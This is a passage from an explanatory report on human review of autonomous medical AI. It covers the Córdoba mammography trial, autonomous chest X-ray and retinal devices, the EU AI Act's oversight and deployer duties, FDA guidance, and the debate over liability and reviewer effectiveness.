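Quantitative PCR is a laboratory test that copies genetic material repeatedly and measures how soon a fluorescent signal appears. In a chapter of RAPS's handbook *Software as a Medical Device*, Cobbaert writes that the FDA requires manufacturers of one AI application for this test to prevent the molecular biologist from intervening. The stated reason is that the AI alone is more precise and reliable than the AI and the biologist together. Locking the software also prevents a laboratory from using fewer control samples than the test requires.

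COCIR repeats the example but cites only a personal communication from Cobbaert in February 2020. Neither publication names the product or gives error rates.

The FDA's published reviews support the claim only in part. The *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for TaqPath, a COVID-19 test, describes software that interprets every sample automatically. The test looks for three viral genes. If it finds two or more, the sample is positive, and if it finds only one, the result is inconclusive and the laboratory must retest. The summary lists automated interpretation as a feature that TaqPath shares with an earlier product, not as a remedy for human error.

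The FDA summary for an influenza test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention states that everyone who reports results should be trained to interpret them. The FDA therefore has no general rule against human interpretation of PCR results. It may have prohibited it for the product Cobbaert had in mind, but no public FDA document appears to confirm this.

Some PCR software that uses machine learning keeps a human reviewer for doubtful results. Thermo Fisher's *Introducing UgenTec's FastFinder assay plugins* describes a program that flags suspicious samples, such as a weak positive next to a strong one, and blocks each result until a trained professional confirms or rejects it.

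PCR is also unusually well suited to automation because a run can include built-in checks, which a mammogram lacks. Each TaqPath run has a positive and a negative control, and if either gives the wrong result, the software marks that control invalid and the laboratory has to investigate.

### Two-thirds of mammograms without a reader

The best prospective evidence on exams that no human reads comes from a trial in Córdoba, Spain, which Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71, of whom 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines several X-rays into a three-dimensional image.

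The trial had a paired design, so every exam went through both strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI. In the AI strategy, software called Transpara first scored the exam's risk from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

Each woman served as her own comparison, so differences between groups of women could not distort the result, as they may have in PRAIM. The design also protected the participants, because radiologists still read every exam under the standard strategy. The AI strategy would have missed the cancers that radiologists found in exams the AI had cleared.

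| | Two radiologists without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy left 19,917 exams (63.6%) unread by a human and found 30 more cancers, an increase of 15.2%. It also recalled roughly 220 more women, an increase of 14.8%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that recalls met the trial's criterion, but the criterion allowed an increase of at most 5%.

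Leaving exams unread can't increase the number of cancers found, so the extra detection must have come from the AI's help with the exams that radiologists did read. Because the trial tested both changes at once, its headline result doesn't show that removing the reader improved accuracy. Testing that would have required a third strategy in which radiologists read every exam with AI.

### The cancers in the unread exams

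Of the 252 cancers found, both strategies found 174, only the AI strategy found 54, and only the standard strategy found 24. The AI had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist would have seen them under the AI strategy. Radiologists working with the AI read the other 13 and did not recall the women.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a post by Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares the 11 cancers with the 54 that radiologists missed without AI. The fair comparison is between 24 and 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

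Eleven cancers in 19,917 exams is about one in 1,800, so two radiologists would have had to do about 3,600 readings for each cancer found. The cancers were also hard to see. ScreenPoint reports that for 91% of them, which would be ten of the 11, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer. Radiologists might have found even fewer if the exams had carried "normal" tags, as in PRAIM.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, although these made up less than half of the unread exams. The AI may be worse at reading tomosynthesis. Or radiologists may overlook cancers on ordinary mammograms that they would find on tomosynthesis, which would partly explain the low count for ordinary mammograms.

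The trial can't show how many cancers the AI and the radiologists both missed. OncoDaily notes that the paired design did not allow the researchers to assess interval cancers. Women were diagnosed even if only one strategy found their cancer, so the two strategies can't be compared on interval cancers. Researchers could still count the interval cancers that followed exams the AI had rated low risk. In the Norwegian study of Vara's software, exams classified as normal had far more interval cancers than screen-detected ones.

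The number of cancers left unread also depends on the threshold. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, a Norwegian simulation with 99,489 exams, treating scores of 1 to 7 as normal would have left 70.8% of exams unread, including 21 of the 688 cancers found by screening. A cut-off of 5 would have left 55.4% of exams unread, including 15 of the cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, therefore treats the workload saving as the operator's choice rather than a property of the technology.

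ScreenPoint states that neither Transpara's FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. Vara's European certificate does.

### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, ChestLink removes an X-ray from the radiologists' worklist only if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. All other X-rays stay on the list, including those that look clearly abnormal.

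In 2023 Louis Plesner and colleagues published a test of ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software on its own would have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal, or about 8% of all the X-rays. It would also have reported 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal, so 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared would have been errors. That proportion is high, but most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. It should be much lower at a clinic where most patients are healthy.

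The radiologists' original reports had missed far more, identifying only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays. Some of those omissions were probably harmless, since radiologists often leave out findings that the treating doctor already knows about. Even so, the result suggests that a human reading is not automatically safer.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to test for it autonomously in primary care. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and the software decides whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. No clinician needs to interpret the photographs. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and those who test negative repeat the test in 12 months.

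The software also checks whether the photographs are good enough to grade. If they are not, the operator takes them again, and a patient whose eyes still can't be graded should see a specialist. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues ran the trial that supported the authorisation, with 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software could grade about 96% of participants. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and gave a negative result for about 90% of those without it.

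If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a device with this accuracy misses 13 of them, who are then told to come back in a year. It also sends about 90 healthy patients to a specialist, who can correct the mistake. Despite the missed cases, the device may still help the many people with diabetes who never have the yearly eye exam they need, because for them it doesn't replace a human reviewer.

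| Device | What it decides alone | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Transpara, as used in the Córdoba trial | Low-risk mammograms are normal | All other exams, to two radiologists |
| ChestLink | High-confidence normal chest X-rays | All other X-rays, to a radiologist |
| LumineticsCore | Whether there is more than mild retinopathy | Positive results and ungradable eyes, to a specialist |
| TaqPath | Whether the virus is present | Inconclusive samples, for a retest and then to the patient's clinician |

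All of these devices still hand over cases they can't decide, so they remove human review only when the device is confident. In the three imaging examples, a person also sees every patient with a suspicious result. Nearly all the errors that escape review are therefore false negatives, which are usually more dangerous than false positives.

An image-quality check is also a limited way to detect when a device's output may be unreliable. It will catch a blurred photograph but pass a sharp one of an eye with an unusual disease.

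### Checking a sample afterwards

When no person reviews a device's decisions, nobody sees a confident error at the time. The usual solution is to audit a sample of the decisions later. Cobbaert would supervise the eye-surgery robot this way. Unlike the robot's movements, though, a mammogram can wait for a person to read it, and hospitals skip that reading to save work.

Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* reports that people regularly audit a sample of ChestLink's outputs, but it doesn't state how large the sample is or what the audits have found. Hardian is a consultancy, and ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, is a client. For retinal devices, a clinic can keep the photographs and have human graders reread some of them. The software also gets another chance to find a missed case at the yearly repeat test, though it may make the same mistake again.

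An audit of a random 5% of the unread exams in the Córdoba data would cover about 1,000 exams and probably include no more than one of the 11 missed cancers. Most of these had been noticed by only one of the two radiologists, so a single auditor would find none in about three out of four such samples. If the AI's miss rate rose tenfold, the same auditor would find about three cancers on average. An audit of this size is therefore useful for detecting a large drop in performance, but does little for individual women whose cancers were missed.

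A programme could also match every unread exam with later diagnoses, as in the Norwegian study. But it might not learn of a miss until the next screening round, which is two years later in Córdoba.

Discovering a fault late matters more for software than for a single radiologist, because it can affect every hospital that uses the product. FDA's *Potential for False Positive Results with Abbott Molecular Inc. Alinity m SARS-CoV-2* (2021) warned laboratories that the software of PCR kits already in use could produce false positives.

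Running a device alongside human readers before it works alone can catch some faults earlier. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites without letting it influence care. The threshold had to be recalibrated because the live data differed from the older data. If the software had been clearing exams alone, the wrong threshold would have affected patients.

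Elías-Cabot and colleagues want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI in place before any programme leaves exams unread by a radiologist, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Both measures are sensible, but they mainly detect problems that affect many exams.

Audits have one advantage over routine review, which is that an auditor can read the exam without knowing the AI's verdict and so can't be swayed by it. A thousand of these independent readings may reveal more about the device than 20,000 quick reviews of exams the AI has already labelled "normal".

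### Harder work for the remaining readers

When the AI removes the easy exams, radiologists read only the rest. In Córdoba, about 21 in every 1,000 exams that the AI passed to radiologists showed a cancer that at least one strategy found, compared with 8 per 1,000 overall. Research on rare targets suggests that this higher rate should help radiologists.

Radiologists who know that the AI has removed the low-risk exams may also become too suspicious of the rest. All of the AI strategy's recalls came from the third of exams that radiologists read, and the radiologists recalled about 15% of those women. The AI's marks could also explain the extra recalls, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

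Local rules may also have contributed. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the same programme, either reader could recall a woman without a consensus conference. If the trial followed this rule, no conference filtered out false alarms. A German programme, which has such a conference, might see a smaller increase.

The percentage of reading time saved is also smaller than the percentage of exams left unread, because easy exams are quick to read. If exams the AI clears would take half as long to read as those it passes to a clinician, leaving 63.6% of exams unread saves about 47% of reading time.

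The trial could not show how radiologists' reading changes after years without easy exams, because the standard strategy still required humans to read every exam. Trainees may be affected most, because they learn what normal variation looks like by reading thousands of healthy women's mammograms. A programme could return some of the low-risk exams to the worklist without marking them as low-risk. This would give radiologists practice with normal cases and provide an independent audit of the AI, but it would take back some of the time saved.

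## What the law asks of the human reviewer

The European Union's AI Act will require manufacturers to design most AI medical devices so that a person can oversee them (Article 14), and hospitals to assign a suitable person to do it (Article 26). Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The United States has no comparable statute, but the FDA shapes the reviewer's role through guidance on how manufacturers should test devices and which software it regulates.

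### What the manufacturer must build

The Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority of medical software. The official text on human oversight is the European Commission's *Article 14*.

Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the device "effectively" while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 2 covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a manufacturer that can foresee over-trust has to plan for it.

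Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the device's risks, autonomy and setting. The manufacturer can build safeguards into the device, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For the prostate device, the manufacturer could build in a button that sends any scan to a radiologist, and could instruct the hospital to have a radiologist reread 50 cleared scans a month.

Paragraph 4 lists what the device must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples are mine.

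| The overseer must be able to | Example for the prostate device |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the device's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that it clears far more scans since the hospital bought a new scanner |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a "no significant cancer" result can discourage a careful look |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know that a calibrated 98% still means two errors in 100 |
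| (d) Decide not to use the device, or override its output | Send a scan that scored 98% to a radiologist |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the device in a safe state | Switch off the rule-out so that radiologists read every scan |

The "safe state" is easy to define for software that reads images, because the work goes back to people. It is harder to define for an insulin pump, since cutting off insulin is itself dangerous. The pump might fall back to the rates programmed for manual use, but these are safe only if they are up to date and the wearer knows that the pump has switched to them.

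Article 14 doesn't require a person to look at every output. Paragraph 5 comes close to requiring this for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. The article has no similar rule for cancer diagnosis, so a product like Vara's, which reports some mammograms without a radiologist, could probably comply if somebody monitors the system and can return a site to having radiologists read every mammogram. It is debatable whether that is "effective" oversight of a single woman's mammogram, and no court can have settled the question for medical devices, because the article doesn't yet apply to them.

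### A duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias

Point (b) is unusual because it brings a finding from psychology into law. It requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the manufacturer, which must make this awareness possible, and the organisation that uses the system.

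Awareness is also a weak remedy. Qazi's physicians had been trained in AI, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. A manufacturer could try to satisfy point (b) with a paragraph in the manual and a warning at login, but neither would make a radiologist search the image for longer after seeing a "normal" tag.

A stricter reading would start from the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. If a manufacturer's own tests showed that reviewers miss half of the device's errors, it would be hard to argue that those reviewers can oversee it effectively, however well they understand automation bias. But the Act sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch, and doesn't explicitly require manufacturers to measure that share. Technical standards could do both, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that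 amends the AI Act, gives the delay as one of its reasons.

### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of "deployers", the organisations that use high-risk AI. A hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the device's purpose.

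It must also monitor the device. If it has reason to think the device may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately.

Article 26 doesn't mention time. "Necessary support" could include enough time per case, but the hospital remains free to organise its own staff. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist with full authority to overrule the AI, then schedule so many exams that the radiologist rarely uses that authority.

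The rule on record-keeping could matter more for finding confident errors. Hospitals must keep the device's automatic logs for a period that suits the device's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be found until the next exam two years later. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not check what the software had reported on the earlier mammogram.

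Article 26 also includes a duty to tell people when high-risk AI makes or assists a decision about them, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. The duty doesn't cover a device that is high-risk only because of device law, so it wouldn't oblige a hospital to tell a woman that no radiologist had read her mammogram, though other laws might.

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite a survey for the European Commission in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. A patient who wears an insulin pump at home has no duties under Article 26, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. There may also be no organisation with a duty to make sure that the patient is competent to oversee the pump.

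### When the European rules start

The duties in both articles apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date from 2 August 2027. Some guidance for hospitals, including the paper by Dennstädt and colleagues, still gives August 2026.

The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone but changed their reach. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, shows three changes that affect reviewers:

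- **Older devices.** If a device is on the market before August 2028, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Devices intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The rule covers users as well as manufacturers, so a private hospital with an older device may have no duties under Article 26 for years.
- **Overlap with device law.** By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and can then limit the Act's requirements. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. The manufacturer's duty to design for oversight could therefore shrink while the hospital's duty to provide an overseer stayed the same.
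- **Training.** A separate duty to promote "AI literacy" among staff already applies. Organisations must now take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

A bigger change may follow, in which the AI requirements for medical devices move into device law. The European Parliament wanted this during the negotiations. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. The final Omnibus made the move only for machinery. Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and device law, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms.

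The dispute has now shifted to a revision of device law. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* calls the revision "the critical vehicle" for concerns that the Omnibus left unresolved. Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, would also have to agree.

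If medical devices were treated the same way as machinery, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers fairly complain about doing similar paperwork twice. But existing device law concentrates on the manufacturer, so the hospital's duty to provide a competent and supported reviewer would be the easiest requirement to lose.

### The FDA's position

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for AI-enabled devices. It recommends describing how the device fits into clinical work and how much of that work it automates. It also recommends testing the software alone and, where the result depends on both the clinician and the device, testing them together. In radiology this joint test is usually a reader study, in which radiologists assess the same cases with and without AI. Usability tests can show whether users find and understand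 the information they need.

The FDA guidance is more concrete about testing than Article 14, but it was a draft, and even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations. Reader studies also usually report average accuracy, which can hide a failure to catch errors the device made with high confidence.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support addresses the earlier question of whether software counts as a device. A 2016 law excludes some software for clinicians from FDA regulation. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let clinicians independently review the reasons for a recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment".

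The mammography and MRI software in earlier sections can't use this exemption because it analyses images. Software that works from written records can qualify, partly because clinicians are expected to be able to check it themselves. The manufacturer has to make the software's reasons available, but it needn't submit any test of clinician and software together, and nobody has to show that clinicians read the reasons or catch errors by doing so. Explanations did little to help clinicians in Jabbour's 2023 experiment. The model there used X-rays and so would not have qualified, but the result casts doubt on the assumption behind the exemption that clinicians can check software if they are given its reasons.

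In 2026 the FDA also consulted on devices that use generative AI, with a "competency" approach under discussion. Medical training assesses competency by examining a range of skills, because no exam could cover every patient a doctor will meet. Generative AI raises a similar problem, since users can ask it almost anything. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares current tests of AI reasoning to licensing exams and cautions that they don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Examining the AI alone also wouldn't show whether a tired doctor notices a wrong answer, so a competency approach would need a separate test with clinicians to cover oversight.

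### The critics' case

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that relying on a clinician to review AI moves responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention. They would also have to detect errors in systems whose reasoning they can't see, and take final responsibility for those systems' safety.

The article overstates the official position when it describes the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization as all recommending that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. Article 14 contains no such general rule, and the FDA has authorised LumineticsCore to give a result without a clinician reading the photographs. The article's argument is stronger for the many products that do rely on a clinician's signature. It also applies to tools that largely fall outside these rules, where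 the reviewer may be the only safeguard. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, that generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product, and that no regulator checks either.

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a reviewer would need to know. His example, summarised in The Regulatory Review, is an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray and one score has little chance of discovering this. Manufacturers often don't supply the information that would help. They disclosed the racial make-up of the data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved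 between 2012 and 2020.

Hospitals could test each product on their own patients, but Price points out that this takes expertise and staff that small or poorly funded hospitals lack. The work then falls to individual clinicians at the hospitals where they have the least time for it.

*Who's really in the loop?*, an article in the Lancet, goes further and calls human oversight more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. It argues, among other things, that a single reviewer may be unable to see unequal harm. For example, if a device misses 2% of cancers in one group of women and 6% in another, a radiologist who notices a missed cancer can't tell that it belongs to a pattern. Finding the pattern requires someone to compare thousands of results, which a duty on the individual reviewer doesn't ensure.

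### Who is liable for the thyroid nodule

The BMJ article opens with an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The endocrinologist has to choose between the two assessments before anyone knows which is right.

| | Nodule is benign | Nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the AI and order a biopsy** | The patient has an unnecessary procedure, against the doctor's own judgment | The AI has corrected the doctor's mistake |
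| **Override the AI** | The patient avoids a biopsy, but the doctor has to justify and document the decision | Treatment starts late, and the record shows that the doctor dismissed a warning |

Toro-Tobon and colleagues mention liability for the bottom-right outcome, a delayed diagnosis, but the top-left outcome can also lead to a claim. A thyroid biopsy is usually a minor needle procedure, but an unclear result can lead to surgery. If that surgery causes lasting harm, the patient may ask why the doctor went ahead with a biopsy after judging the nodule to be a cyst. Replying that the AI recommended it is unlikely to be a complete answer as long as the law treats the decision as the doctor's.

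To prove negligence, a patient generally has to show not just that the doctor was wrong, but that the care fell below what a competent doctor would have provided and that this caused harm. An endocrinologist who records good reasons for following or overriding the AI may therefore avoid liability. But nobody yet knows exactly what a competent doctor does when an AI disagrees, and courts will decide knowing the outcome.

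The legal risks are also lopsided. Suppose 5 out of 100 nodules in this situation are cancer. A doctor who always follows the AI will order 95 unnecessary biopsies, few of which will lead to a lawsuit. A doctor who always overrides it will spare those 95 patients a biopsy but delay five cancer diagnoses, each with a written warning from the AI in the file. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Article 14 protects the doctor's ability to override the AI, but doing so would be the legally riskier choice, so fear of liability would push doctors towards following alarms, including false ones.

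When the AI's result is reassuring but the doctor is worried, the same fear of liability would favour caution, because a biopsy protects the doctor against the more serious claim. Liability may therefore help counter false reassurance, but only if the doctor has noticed something to worry about, so it can't help with omission errors.

Avoiding AI may not remain safe either. *Beyond Automation* proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI tool is so established and accessible that it is reasonable to expect professionals to consider using it. After that point, a doctor who missed a cancer might have to explain why they hadn't consulted the tool.

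### The defenders' case

Human review can be defended without claiming that doctors are good at catching software errors. *Beyond Automation* separates inference, which AI can increasingly do, from judgment about what to do for a particular patient. It lists four questions for the clinician: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the evidence means in the current situation.

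In the thyroid example, even if the AI is right that the nodule is suspicious, the patient shouldn't necessarily have a biopsy. Many small thyroid cancers grow slowly. A frail 88-year-old with severe heart failure might gain nothing from a diagnosis, while a worried 35-year-old might accept almost any risk to get one. The endocrinologist can ask what the patient wants and learn things the image doesn't show.

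That is a good reason to keep a doctor in charge of treatment, but a weaker one for having a doctor recheck every image, because context helps only if the reviewer has it. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms doesn't usually meet the women and often has little more information about them than the software received. The physicians in the Utah pilot had only the information the AI had gathered.

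The other main argument is that patients need someone who answers to them. A doctor can explain a decision, apologise for a mistake and lose a licence over it, and software can't. I find this persuasive when the doctor really makes the decision. Holding the doctor responsible is less fair when they had 16 seconds to review an output and no realistic chance of finding the error. The patient has somebody to blame, but the people who could have prevented the mistake, by setting a different threshold or a lighter workload, may face no consequences.

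The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Beyond Automation* also argues that meaningful oversight requires competent, independent reviewers, not just a human's presence.

### Making manufacturers liable

One proposal is to have manufacturers pay for more of the harm their devices cause, and European law is moving this way. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law, according to Agent Liability EU's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* (2026). The directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective device can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

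The patient still has to prove that the device was defective, although courts can presume a defect in some technically difficult cases. Confident errors are hard to classify as defects. If a device misses 2% of cancers and its manufacturer disclosed that figure, the manufacturer can argue that a miss is part of the performance everyone accepted. The patient may then have no claim against either the manufacturer for a defect or the doctor for negligence.

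The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of devices that decide alone should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance. This is sensible, since no doctor made the decision. But a company that is liable only for the cases its device decides can reduce its liability by having the device hand over more of them. Clinicians would then take on the doubtful cases and the liability for them, a shift that Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to. The prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues also held clinicians somewhat more responsible in such cases. A rule on manufacturers' liability would therefore also have to cover devices set to hand over more cases than clinicians can properly review.

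### Defining the reviewer's task and testing it

As a short-term measure, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewers clear and limited tasks, with training and continuing support. "Check that the scan shows the whole prostate and that the patient has had no earlier treatment" is a limited task, unlike "verify all results", because a radiologist can do it quickly and an auditor can see whether it happened. The drawback is that somebody else becomes responsible for errors outside the defined task, so the manufacturer or the hospital must have another way to find them.

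In the longer term, Price would have the FDA and medical organisations evaluate how AI performs with minimal clinician oversight, since it might be used where few specialists are available. Experts would later check random samples of its work. A device that performed well under those conditions would also be safer in an overstretched hospital, because its safety wouldn't depend on an attentive reviewer. But checking random samples catches common faults much better than rare ones, as the Córdoba figures showed.

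If a manufacturer does rely on reviewers to catch wrong outputs, a regulator could require it to measure what share they catch. This would give the word "effectively" in Article 14 a testable meaning, but it would take a large study. Estimating a catch rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points requires roughly 80 wrong outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong, as might be the case in practice, reviewers would have to assess about 8,000 outputs, or 400 for each of 20 radiologists. If half the outputs were wrong, 160 would be enough, but the test would probably overstate the catch rate.

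Hospitals could collect the 8,000 assessments over several months by planting known errors, as Evans and colleagues did. They would have to remove each planted case before anyone acted on it, and their radiologists would have to accept being tested. Both are manageable. Article 26 already requires hospitals to monitor the device, though not the people who review its output.
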